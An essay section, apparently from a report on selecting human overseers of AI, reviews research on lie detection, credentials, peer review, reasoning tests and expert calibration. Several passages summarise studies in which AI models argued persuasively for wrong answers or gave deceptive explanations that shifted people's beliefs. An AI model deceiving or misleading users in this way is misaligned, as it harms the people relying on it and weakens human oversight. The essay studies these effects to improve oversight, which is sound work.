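A test can reveal differences in skill only if its items contain something to detect. In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) examined whether people do poorly because they look for the wrong signs or because liars' behaviour gives few signs to find. According to Cash and colleagues, the results supported the second explanation. Judges may therefore have differed little because they were tested on short clips of strangers, which would give even a talented judge few signs to detect. Bond and DePaulo excluded studies that gave judges training, aids such as a polygraph, or prior acquaintance with the speaker, so their result doesn't cover judges who have better evidence.

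Judges are more accurate when they have something to compare a statement with. In 2010, Blair, Levine and Shaw reported that judges given background information about the situation a speaker was describing averaged 75% accuracy, compared with 57% for judges without it. Law and colleagues cite 71% accuracy for methods that analyse the content of what people say. They also mention the strategic use of evidence, in which an interviewer holds back evidence until the suspect has committed to a story that the evidence may contradict.

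Better questions can help people catch lies even if they have no training or special talent. In experiments by the communication researcher Timothy Levine, people play a trivia game for money and get a chance to cheat while the experimenter is out of the room. An interviewer then asks them about it, and those who cheated usually have to lie or confess. In a 2010 experiment by Levine, Shaw and Shulman, students who watched interviews made up of harmless background questions were right only 44% of the time, while students who watched interviews with questions designed to expose cheating were right 68% of the time.

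In a 2014 study by Levine and colleagues, expert interviewers scored much higher. One expert questioned 33 players and was right about all of them. Five other experts conducted 89 interviews and correctly judged whether the player had cheated in 98% of them. Students who watched recordings were right about 79% of the first expert's interviews and 94% of a sample of the others'. The experts' advantage therefore came largely from what they got people to say.

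The experiments compared the six experts with viewers, not with amateurs who conducted their own interviews, so these scores do not show that the experts were better than other people would have been at the same task. The interviewers also knew exactly what each player might have done and when, which made their job easier than that of an investigator who does not know whether anything happened. Still, the results show that a judge who can question a speaker may be far more accurate than the 54% average suggests, and that a test in which judges only watch could miss the skill that matters.

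Cash and colleagues also describe a study in which Vrij and colleagues asked people unexpected questions, for example asking them to draw the layout of a place they claimed to have visited. Liars had not prepared for this, and the answers made it possible to classify 80% of liars and truth-tellers correctly.

An employer's test of overseers should therefore let candidates choose what to ask and what to look up, if the job allows it. The test should also record skill at asking revealing questions separately from skill at interpreting the answers. An organisation could then use different people for each task, and those who interpret answers well may be much easier to find.

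### Deception without a face

An AI system that answers in text has no voice or face to read. The transcript results suggest that this matters little, since people catch lies about as well from a transcript as from a full recording, and better than from silent video. Text also gives judges fewer cues that fit the stereotype of the nervous liar.

But some features of text make people believe it, whether or not those features are signs of honesty. Cash and colleagues found that people were more likely to believe descriptions, true or false, that the speakers had practised. They also cite Vrij and Baxter, who found that judges tended to believe long, detailed accounts and disbelieve short denials. An AI system can answer almost anything fluently and in detail on its first attempt, and the detail can make a wrong answer more believable, as in the failed First Proof submissions.

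Some interview methods may not work on AI systems. Surprise questions work on people partly because inventing a lie takes mental effort, and there is no reason to assume that an AI system falters in the same way. But a judge can put the same question to an AI system in several separate conversations and compare the answers, which no police interviewer can do with a suspect. The judge can also ask for sources, run the code or check a calculation. These checks catch honest mistakes as well as lies. Signs of nervousness could at best reveal that a speaker does not believe what he or she is saying, so they would not expose an honest mistake.

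Checking AI work for planted errors seems to give judges more evidence than watching strangers for lies. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, the teachers who checked an AI's scores had a group *d′* about four times the average in the lie-detection studies, which leaves more room for individuals to differ in skill.

Studies of AI systems that argue for falsehoods give less reason for optimism. Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) had people take a quiz while chatting with either an AI model or a person with a financial incentive to persuade them, who pushed them towards a right or a wrong answer. The AI was more persuasive than the humans in both directions, and people's scores fell when it argued for wrong answers. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was far weaker than those available now.

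In an experiment by Danry and colleagues (2025), nearly 1,200 people judged whether statements such as news headlines were true after reading an AI's explanation. Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. Neither distrust of AI nor a high score on a test of reflective thinking reliably protected people. People did find an explanation less credible when its reasoning did not support its conclusion, which suggests that they can judge an argument by its content when they can see the flaw.

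These two experiments measured how far AI persuasion moves people on average, not whether the same people resist it each time. To find that out, researchers could give a few hundred judges the same set of honest and deceptive AI conversations and see whether those who do well on one half also do well on the other. Some judges should only read the conversations, while others ask their own questions and check the claims. If people differ consistently only in the second group, the weak results from decades of lie-detection research would reflect the limits of passive viewing more than those of the viewers.

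## What do credentials and experience predict?

People who don't know a subject can't spot some errors in it, which is the main reason to hire overseers on their credentials. In November 2023, David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions so that a web search would not give the answer away. Other people who had doctorates in the same field, or were working towards them, got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got only 34%, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing among the four options would score 25%.

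The question writers were trying to write questions that non-experts would get wrong, so these scores show how much subject knowledge can matter rather than how much it usually does. AI developers usually quote results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions chosen by an even stricter filter. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a question qualified only if the expert checkers answered it correctly and at most one of three non-experts did.

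AI models have since overtaken both groups. When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39% against an expert baseline of 70%, according to *FrontierScience*, a paper from OpenAI. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* now lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores are so close to the ceiling. If an expert who gets 70% of such questions right checks a model that gets 96% right, and their mistakes are independent, the model will be right in about nine out of ten disagreements. An expert who always overruled it would therefore usually replace a right answer with a wrong one. Experts may still be useful for checking the model's reasoning step by step, but GPQA doesn't measure that.

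A credential in one subject may not help in another. In Dong and colleagues' study of AI scores for teaching videos, all twelve participants had a degree and teaching experience. The narrator of one biology video said that cells copy their DNA during prophase I, an early stage of the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. Cells actually copy their DNA before division begins. The AI system caught the mistake, but all twelve participants accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One commented that they didn't know enough to judge it.

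### Reviewers who share a field

The evidence that credentials predict judging skill is much weaker when everyone being compared already knows the field. Scientific journals are a good place to test this, because nearly all of their reviewers have relevant training.

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent the same three test papers to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. The researchers had inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each paper. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of reviewers who rejected a paper had spotted this error, compared with under 40% of those who did not reject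 it.

Some of these reviewers received training between papers, either face to face or from a self-taught package, but it made little difference. ASAPbio, a group that works on scientific publishing, notes that the trained reviewers found more major errors at first but had lost the advantage six months later. They also became more likely to recommend rejection. Every test paper was flawed, so the trial could not show how far training had simply made reviewers more inclined to find fault.

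Other attempts at training have done no better. Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* reports a randomised trial in which pairing new reviewers with senior ones did not improve the new reviewers' reviews.

If reviewers are hard to train, journals need to pick good ones. In *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, Callaham and Tercier (2007) tested whether reviewers' training and experience predict the quality of their reviews. The editors of *Annals of Emergency Medicine* score every review from 1 to 5. Callaham and Tercier asked 306 of the journal's reviewers about their training and careers, then compared the answers with the scores of 2,856 reviews those reviewers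 wrote over four years.

Academic rank, formal training in appraising research and experience of leading a funded project did not predict better reviews. After adjustment for the other variables, the odds of an acceptable review were nearly twice as high for people who worked in a university-run hospital or had assessed grant applications. People who had served on a research ethics board wrote worse reviews, for no obvious reason. Even all the variables combined were little better than guessing, which would give an area under the curve of 0.50. They scored 0.52 for separating acceptable reviews from unacceptable ones and 0.53 for separating excellent reviews from satisfactory ones.

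Earlier studies, which Callaham and Tercier summarise, mostly agree. In 1998 Nick Black and colleagues examined reviews of 420 manuscripts at the BMJ. Reviewers under 40 and those trained in epidemiology or statistics wrote better reviews, but age and training together explained only 2% of the variation in quality, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.14. In a 1985 study of another medical journal, the most eminent reviewers had the lowest proportion of good reviews and refused the most requests to review.

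A 1993 study by Evans and colleagues found that four characteristics together strongly predicted good reviews, but two of them have nothing to do with credentials. Reviewers who were under 40, worked at a top institution, knew the editor personally and did not know who had written the paper had an 87% chance of writing a good review. The chance was 7% for reviewers with none of these characteristics. Only 4% of reviewers had all four. Knowing the editor may also be partly a measure of track record, because the editor may know the quality of the reviewer's earlier work.

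All of these prediction studies measured a review's quality by an editor's opinion of it. An editor doesn't know every error in a manuscript, so a thorough and helpful review could score well even if it missed an important one. The studies show that credentials barely predict which reviews editors value, but they are weaker evidence about who finds the errors.

Dong and colleagues had a firmer standard, because they planted the errors themselves and left out any that required outside knowledge to spot. Their twelve participants caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the AI's correct scores. They were clearly reluctant to flag (*c* of about 0.7). With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, they would have caught about 71% of the errors but also flagged 29% of the correct scores. They caught 55% of the errors that shifted a score by four points on the five-point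 scale, but only 29% of those that shifted it by two.

The study tested only people with teaching experience on the planted errors, so it cannot show what the credential added. It does suggest that people with similar credentials can differ a good deal. When participants rated the videos before seeing the AI's scores, each participant's average distance from the group's consensus ranged from 0.58 to 1.00 points.

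### Status and years of experience

Professionals often judge each other by reputation, and they agree closely about who has a good one. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 people in fields such as medicine, ecology and the control of animal diseases. Participants briefly introduced themselves, then rated how well they expected each person in the room, including themselves, to answer factual questions about their field. Self-ratings correlated with peer ratings at 0.68 to 0.94. In every workshop, people with more years of experience got higher ratings.

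The participants then estimated quantities whose true values the researchers knew, first alone and then again after discussing the questions. The correlation between a person's rating and the size of their errors ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 in the first round and from −0.47 to 0.12 in the second. A negative correlation means that higher-rated people were more accurate, but none of the correlations was statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues concluded that each group contained someone who was consistently fairly accurate, but "the only way to identify them is to test participants."

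That conclusion is a little too strong. The groups had 13 to 25 members, who answered only five to ten questions each, so luck would have hidden all but a strong relationship. Higher-rated people were more accurate in four of the six groups in the first round and five of the six in the second. The average correlation between rating and accuracy, weighted by group size, is about 0.18 in both rounds. Reputation probably does predict accuracy to some extent, but far less than the participants thought.

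*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports a similar result from the same kind of exercise in natural resource management. There was no clear difference in accuracy among the 76 participants by academic title, type of employer or age, but those who had published at least one paper or technical report were somewhat better calibrated than the rest.

Years of experience are also a poor guide in ordinary hiring. *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) combined 81 samples of workers. Experience before hiring correlated 0.06 with how well people did the new job, or 0.07 when the experience was in relevant work. Experience predicted performance somewhat better when people had just started the job.

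*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares this with other ways of choosing staff. The last column below shows how far the chosen people's performance would exceed the average applicant's, according to the selection-gain formula, if an employer took the top 20% on each measure.

| Basis for choosing | Correlation with job performance | Gain (standard deviations) |
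|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Sample of the work | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | 0.10 |

An influential earlier estimate of how well experience predicts job performance was 0.18. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains that this figure measured whether people who have spent longer in their present job do it better. An employer choosing among applicants instead needs to know how well their earlier experience predicts performance in a new job.

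These figures cover all kinds of jobs, few of which resemble checking an AI's work, and many of the figures are based on supervisors' ratings. They also include no reliable estimate for degrees, because Sackett and colleagues did not have enough information to re-estimate the value of education. Still, tests of job knowledge predict performance fairly well, while years of experience barely predict it. Passport officers' years of service likewise don't predict how well they match faces to photographs.

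### Why a useful credential can look worthless

GPQA compared people inside a field with people outside it, while the journal studies compared insiders with one another, so both sets of results can be right. A credential may work well for screening out people who know too little, but badly for ranking the rest.

Part of the reason is statistical. If an employer admits only people with a lot of knowledge, they will differ less in knowledge than the applicants did, and small differences can't explain much. Psychologists call this range restriction. If knowledge correlates *r* with judging skill among all applicants, and the spread of knowledge among those admitted is a fraction *u* of what it was, then

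correlation among those admitted = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

Suppose the correlation among all applicants is 0.5, and the employer admits only those who know the most.

| Applicants admitted | Spread of knowledge (*u*) | Correlation with judging skill |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Top half | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Top 10% | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Top 1% | 0.31 | 0.18 |

Admitting the top 10% helps a lot in this example. If applicants' accuracy has a spread of 8 percentage points, those admitted will be about 7 points more accurate than the average applicant. But a researcher who studied only those admitted would find a correlation of 0.23, or less if the measure of performance was noisy, and might conclude that knowledge hardly matters. In the extreme case, where everyone studied has the same degree, the degree has no correlation with performance.

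*Who makes a good peer reviewer?*, a post on a Harvard blog, applies this argument to Callaham and Tercier's study, suggesting that almost anyone the journal would consider had enough intelligence and training to review well. The journal did screen its reviewers by dropping those who regularly wrote unsatisfactory reviews, and only 7% of the reviews in the study were unsatisfactory.

But restricted range can't explain all the results. Of the study's reviewers, 57% had formal training in appraising research and 43% did not, so this credential varied about as much as a yes-or-no trait can. It may have failed to predict quality because reviewers without the training had to be good in some other way to keep being invited, while trained reviewers could be more ordinary. Among those who remained, the two groups would then look alike even if the training was valuable. The same thing could happen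 at an AI company that waives its degree requirement for impressive candidates. Its overseers without degrees might do as well as the others, but that wouldn't show that the company could drop the requirement for everyone.

Range restriction can also be used to explain away any disappointing result. Sackett and colleagues showed that psychologists had for decades made large corrections for it in studies that probably needed little correction. Removing those corrections was the main reason their estimate for tests of general mental ability fell from 0.51 to 0.31. Only three studies of work experience measured the restriction, and in them applicants varied just 5% more than the people hired. Correcting for such a small difference would leave the correlation of 0.07 almost unchanged.

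An employer could therefore require subject knowledge and then use other evidence to choose among the people who have it. A short test of that knowledge may be a better requirement than a degree, because it would admit people who taught themselves and exclude those whose degree is in the wrong part of the field.

### When experience builds skill

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, while his colleague Gary Klein admired the rapid decisions of experienced firefighters and nurses. In a joint 2009 paper, they agreed that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The work must offer noticeable cues that are reliably linked to what happens next, and people must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is not a good sign that either condition holds.

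Weather forecasting meets both conditions. Burgman and colleagues point out that each forecast belongs to a particular person and can be checked against the weather within days. Professional lie catchers are worse off, because a police officer may never learn which suspects were lying.

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau sorted professions by how well their members performed in studies of judgment. Livestock judges, chess masters, accountants and test pilots did well. Clinical psychologists, parole officers, stockbrokers and people who select staff did badly, and doctors and nurses had mixed results. Shanteau argued that the nature of the work explained much of the difference. People in the successful professions mostly judged things rather than human behaviour, faced similar problems repeatedly, and got feedback. Political experts forecast events that rarely repeat, so in that respect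 they resemble the less successful professions.

Social scientists had similar trouble during the COVID-19 pandemic. Grossmann, Hutcherson and Varnum (2023), in *The limits of expert judgment*, describe a competition in which more than 100 teams of social scientists forecast changes in areas such as well-being, prejudice and political polarisation. The teams were generally no more accurate than members of the public, and often less accurate than simple statistical models. But they did better on subjects where they had specific expertise, so knowing the topic had some value even in a field with poor feedback.

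Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The doctor felt patients' tongues without washing between examinations and so gave them the disease, but each new case seemed to confirm the doctor's skill.

How much feedback overseers of AI get on their judgments depends on the task. A programmer who approves an AI's code may see it fail a test within minutes, while an annotator who rates chatbot answers may never find out that one contained a false statement. A few years of experience could therefore build real skill in the programmer but might mostly build habits in the annotator. Kahneman and Klein also observed that professionals can be skilled at some parts of their job and not at others. A programmer who is good at finding accidental bugs may have had no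 practice at finding deliberate sabotage.

When the work itself gives no feedback, employers can supply it, for example by telling annotators which planted errors they missed. To help, the feedback probably has to tell people whether they were right, not just what someone thought of their work. *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* found that when journal editors sent reviewers comments and scores for their reviews, later reviews did not improve.

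### How a novice can choose between experts

In the 2001 paper *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree when the novice can't check what either one says. A judge of a debate between two AI systems can be in much the same position. Goldman considered five kinds of evidence that the novice might use.

Credentials from universities and licensing bodies, like the opinions of colleagues, are third-party assessments of an expert, and they are only as good as the assessors. In Burgman and colleagues' workshops, for example, participants agreed with each other about who the experts were but were mostly wrong about who would be accurate.

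The novice can also count how many other experts take each side. Goldman's main objection is that numbers add little when people get their views from the same place. Suppose three experts are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and both answers are equally likely at the outset. If the three reach the same answer independently, the chance that they are right is about 93%. If two of them just repeat the first expert's answer, the chance is still 70%. The same calculation applies to a panel of overseers who all trained at one company, or who all consult the same AI model before they vote.

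Evidence of interests and biases is easier for novices to get, because they can find out who pays an expert without understanding the expert's subject. This evidence helps them choose between two experts when only one has something to gain, but it can't reveal a bias that everyone in the field shares.

Goldman thought that past track records might be the best evidence. He argued that a novice who can't check an expert's present claims can still check some of the past ones, because some claims become checkable with time. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse in a particular town on a particular day many years from now, but when the day comes, anyone there can see whether it happens. Experts who are repeatedly right about such things have shown that they know something, so it is reasonable to give their other claims in the same field more weight.

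The remaining evidence is the argument itself. A novice often can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other keeps changing the subject. Goldman considered this an indirect and risky sign of who knows more, because quick, confident replies may come from debating skill. AI systems can produce such replies on either side of a question. Novices would be better protected if they could tell when a conclusion doesn't follow from the reasons given, which is sometimes possible without knowing whether those reasons are true.

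## Do reasoning tests pick out people who spot bad arguments?

Some people notice more quickly than others when a conclusion doesn't follow from the reasons given for it. Psychologists have several short tests of this ability and of the habits of mind that go with it. If these tests identified good judges of AI work, an employer could screen hundreds of applicants in an afternoon without writing any questions about the job.

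### What the tests ask

The Cognitive Reflection Test uses questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In its best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The three original questions all need arithmetic, so psychologists later wrote verbal ones. In one, a runner overtakes the person in second place, and the test-taker has to say what place the runner is in now. The tempting answer is first, but the correct answer is second.

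Numeracy scales test how well people handle proportions and probabilities. A typical question might be how many of 10,000 parts are likely to be faulty if one in 500 is (the answer is 20).

In a syllogism test, people judge whether a conclusion follows from two premises, regardless of whether they believe it. For example, "whales are mammals" is true, but it doesn't follow from "all mammals breathe air" and "whales breathe air." The same reasoning would imply that lizards are mammals. People often accept invalid arguments like this because they agree with the conclusion.

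The Argument Evaluation Test, by the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West, is the reasoning test most like the work of judging AI arguments. Participants first say how far they agree with a list of opinions, and later read short disputes about them. In an invented example, Dale wants to ban electric scooters because they injure pedestrians, a critic replies that bicycles injure more, and Dale answers that scooters are ugly. Participants assume that the stated facts are true and rate how strong Dale's answer is. The examiner then calculates how closely each person's ratings follow those of experts, and how closely they follow the person's own opinions.

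Actively open-minded thinking is a willingness to look for evidence against one's own views and to change one's mind. Psychologists usually measure it by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness". In Stanovich and West's research, people who described themselves as open-minded judged arguments more objectively. But those participants were not applying for a job, and an applicant can easily guess which answers an employer wants.

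### Telling true news from false

Most of the evidence on what these tests predict comes from experiments in which people judge news headlines. In 2019 the psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that people with higher reflection scores were better at telling real political headlines from fake ones. They concluded that people who fall for fake news mostly aren't thinking hard enough. *Emotional responses and engagement with misinformation in adolescents* summarises this research as showing that reflective people believe less false news even when it fits their views.

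Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, pooled the raw data from 31 American experiments, in which 11,561 people made 256,337 judgments about whether headlines were true or false. On average, people were right 68% of the time. Of the personal characteristics in the model, reflection scores had the strongest link with sensitivity, the ability to tell true headlines from false ones, with a coefficient of 0.66. The coefficient was 0.38 for age, with older people doing better, and 0.07 for education, too small to distinguish from zero. Reflective people were also somewhat more inclined to call any headline false.

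Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, report correlations, which are easier to compare with results for other hiring methods. They had 274 Americans judge 80 political headlines, and another 222 people, mostly British, judge 80 statements about COVID-19 vaccines. Half of the items in each set were false. Participants also completed 15 measures of thinking style and personality, including a seven-question reflection test.

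| Measure | Correlation with sensitivity, politics | Correlation with sensitivity, vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Intellectual humility (self-rated) | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Belief in conspiracies in general | −0.14 | −0.48 |

By the selection-gain formula, hiring the top 20% on the reflection test would raise average sensitivity to false vaccine claims from a *d′* of 1.21 to about 1.52. With a neutral criterion, accuracy would rise from 73% to about 78% for vaccine claims and from about 60% to 64% for political headlines. This is a useful improvement for seven questions, but people took the test and judged the headlines in the same half-hour, so a careless participant would do badly on both, which would strengthen the correlation. Performance months later in a job would probably be harder to predict.

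Giving applicants several of these tests adds less than one might hope. Hubeny and colleagues analysed reflection, open-mindedness, belief in conspiracies and the tendency to find nonsense profound together, and found that a single underlying trait accounted for most of their link with sensitivity.

Headlines also come without reasons, so readers judge them by what they already know and by whether they stop to think. These results therefore don't show who can find the flaw in a long argument. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, a high reflection score did not reliably protect people from an AI's deceptive explanations.

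### Judging a model that is usually right

The most direct test in AI oversight is the first experiment in *Confirmation bias*, by Gabriel Recchia and colleagues. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four hard questions with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants first guessed alone and said how sure they were. They then questioned GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, and answered again. Half the participants read two AI-written arguments beforehand, one for each answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, was right on exactly three of each person's four. Participants knew the model was right most of the time but not always.

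People got 55% of the questions right on their own and 71% after talking to the model. They would have got 75% by accepting the model's direct answer every time. That answer was wrong in 192 cases, one for each participant, and people ended up right in 72 of them. In 20 of the 72, the model gave the correct answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer by probing the model in different ways, or both.

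Everyone then took four reasoning tests. Accuracy on the main task correlated 0.25 with numeracy and 0.15 with syllogisms, but had no significant correlation with a verbal reflection test or a logic test called Lolo. Neither numeracy nor syllogisms predicted the outcomes in statistical models that accounted for other factors, such as whether people had read the two arguments.

Each person answered only four questions, though, so the accuracy scores were very noisy. If judges' true accuracy had a spread of 8 points, a reasoning test that correlated 0.3 with true accuracy would be expected to correlate only 0.10 with the measured scores, and a study of this size would detect that correlation less than a third of the time. The reflection test's result is therefore weak evidence that the test is useless. The estimate for numeracy is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.11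 to 0.38.

The fuller models are also inconclusive. Several pooled answers from before and after the conversation, even though people were close to guessing before it. The most complete models of accuracy produced no usable estimate.

The outcome also rewards uncritical acceptance, since a participant who accepted everything the model said would have beaten the average. With only three right answers and one wrong one, the test is too short to measure each person's sensitivity. A better study would give a few hundred people perhaps 50 questions each, with the model wrong on half of them.

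The second experiment in *Confirmation bias* had nearly that many questions, at 48. In it, 106 freelancers read answers from GPT-4, a stronger model, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. The model was again right 75% of the time, and the freelancers were right 73% to 74% of the time. Experience in law, medicine or invented languages did not predict how much confidence people placed in the right answers. Individual accuracy had a standard deviation of only 4 to 6 points, about what luck alone would produce over 48 questions.

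So these judges may have differed little in accuracy, in which case no test could have picked out the best of them. One likely reason is that they relied on the same model. The version published in 2026 reports that people became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong (*Confirmation bias*).

### A result that may be the wrong way round

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) appear to have found that open-minded people are worse at checking AI work. They had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing jobs, and planted an error in three of the plans. For example, one plan for summarising customer reviews included a step that emphasised praise, although many customers were complaining. The researchers counted a review as accurate if the participant's written comments identified the planted error, or found no error in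 a sound plan. Higher open-mindedness scores went with lower accuracy (odds ratio 0.72), which at face value means that each extra unit of open-mindedness cut the odds of an accurate review by 28%.

But the researchers probably coded accuracy backwards in that analysis. Participants asked to identify the assumptions behind the AI's plan before giving a verdict were the most accurate group in the raw data but the least accurate in the statistical model. The model also reversed the raw finding that people did worse on plans with planted errors. Adjusting for personal traits could hardly explain both reversals, because the researchers assigned people to groups without regard to those traits and everyone did all five tasks. If the model was predicting mistakes, more open-minded people made fewer of them, and their odds of an accurate review were about 1.4 times as high for each additional unit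 of open-mindedness.

Another doubt concerns the open-mindedness scale, though the problem is probably just a slip in the study's appendix. The appendix marks only one of the 13 statements as reverse-scored, although agreement with eight of them indicates a closed mind. If the researchers had scored it that way, the scale would mean very little. But twelve people whom they interviewed separately averaged 4.67 out of 6, close to the averages of 4.63 and 4.52 that Hubeny and colleagues found with a similar 13-item scale. With seven statements scored the wrong way, the average would probably have been well below 4. Unless Ghosh and colleagues confirm the coding of accuracy, their result should not count against open-minded judges.

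### Good reasoning in defence of one's own side

A more serious objection is that able people can use their ability to defend what they already believe. Psychologists use the term "myside bias" for the tendency to judge evidence in favour of one's own opinions.

The legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this with a table of results. Suppose that 220 of 300 patients who used a skin cream got better, compared with 105 of 125 who did not use it. The 220 recoveries make the cream look effective, but 73% of users got better, compared with 84% of non-users. Numerate people were better at reading a table like this. Kahan's team then presented the same kind of table as evidence on whether a gun ban reduced crime. This time, numerate people did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed more than the least numerate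 ones. Kahan called this motivated numeracy.

Other researchers have had trouble repeating the result. Some blamed small samples for the mixed findings, but Sultan and colleagues cite large studies with representative samples that also failed to find it. An earlier headline study by Batailler and colleagues found no sign that reflective people were more partisan, according to *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*. In their pooled data, Sultan and colleagues did find that reflective people leaned slightly further towards headlines that suited their side, with a coefficient of 0.16. They suggest that studies disagree partly because some measure ability by numeracy and others by education or intelligence, and they advise caution about their own result because the effect is so small.

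Even if the effect is real, it is not a strong reason to avoid good reasoners, because their advantage in sensitivity was about four times as large in the same data.

There is better support for a weaker claim, that good reasoners are about as biased as everyone else. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 articles with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People told true news from false equally well whether or not it suited their politics, but they were considerably more sceptical of news that did not, by an estimated 0.78 standard deviations. Hubeny and colleagues measured this bias for each participant as the difference between the criterion for congenial and uncongenial statements. For political headlines the average difference was 0.66, larger than the average *d′* of 0.52. The bias correlated with cognitive reflection at 0.11 for politics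 and −0.12 for vaccines, and the figures for open-mindedness were almost the same. Hiring reflective people would therefore improve sensitivity but leave this bias largely unchanged. That could matter a good deal, since *Susceptibility to digital health misinformation*, a review of health research, concludes that myside bias predicts who believes false claims better than numeracy or reflection does.

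People can take sides even on a mathematical proof or a piece of code in which they have no political stake, for example when they want a product to ship or have already approved the first half of a project. An employer can measure this bias directly by giving candidates sound and unsound arguments for conclusions they favour and for conclusions they oppose. The measure had a reliability of 0.70 to 0.75 in Hubeny and colleagues' studies, so people differ fairly consistently in this bias within one subject. Nobody has shown that the bias carries over from one subject to another, so the test arguments should be about the kind of work the overseer will judge.

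### Using the tests as a first filter

The tests are better for removing the weakest applicants than for choosing the best. Suppose that reflection scores correlate 0.3 with judging skill. An employer who rejects the bottom half of scorers then loses about 29% of the applicants whose judging skill is in the top tenth, while one who rejects only the bottom fifth loses about 8% of them. Rejecting the bottom fifth raises the average skill of the remaining applicants by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, but it leaves fewer people to give a longer and more expensive test.

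A filter like this makes most sense for a large and varied pool, such as online annotators. Among mathematicians or engineers who have already passed demanding exams, scores will vary less and so predict less. The bat-and-ball question is so well known that many applicants will remember the answer, and anyone who takes the test at home can ask a chatbot, so an employer should write new questions and supervise the test. Employers should also not rely on applicants to rate their own open-mindedness when a job depends on the answers.

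Numeracy may be the best of these tests for work that involves data. Only one of these experiments compared several tests on people judging an AI's answers, and in it numeracy had the strongest link with accuracy. Reflection and open-mindedness also help to predict who forecasts world events well, which slightly strengthens the case for using reasoning tests. But a correlation of 0.3 leaves over 90% of the variation in judging skill unexplained, so an employer who filters applicants this way still needs to test their judging directly.

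## Does tested calibration identify better judges?

The largest body of evidence on calibration tests comes from risk analysis, where governments need estimates of things nobody can measure directly, such as the future melting of an ice sheet. In 1988 the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed testing the experts first and giving more weight to the estimates of those who did well. Analysts have since used this method, called the classical model, with more than a hundred panels, on subjects from nuclear safety to volcanic eruptions.

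### How the classical model scores experts

The experts first answer seed questions, which come from their own field and have answers that the analyst knows or will soon learn. One American panel had to estimate how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200). Nobody expects the experts to know such a figure, so each gives a low figure, a best guess and a high figure. They should think the true value is equally likely to be above or below the best guess, with a 5% chance that it is below the low figure and a 5% chance that it is above the high one.

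The three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The calibration score measures how plausible an expert's actual results are if those percentages are right. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, illustrate this with a simpler count. When a perfectly calibrated expert answers ten questions, on average one true value will fall outside the range from low to high. The chance that three or more will fall outside is 7%, for four or more it is 1%, and for five or more it is 0.2%.

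The full score uses all four intervals:

mismatch = 2 × number of questions × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

Here *p* is the share of true values that should fall in an interval, *s* is the share that did, and Σ means summing over the four intervals. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least this large by chance. The analyst reads this probability from a standard chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom.

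Experts also get an information score, which is higher when their ranges are narrower. It equals Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*), where *r* is the fraction of the whole scale that each interval covers. Someone who spreads the probability evenly over the scale scores zero. The analyst multiplies each expert's calibration and information scores, gives no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff, and weights the others in proportion to the product. The analyst usually picks the cutoff that gives the panel's combined forecast the best score on the seed questions.

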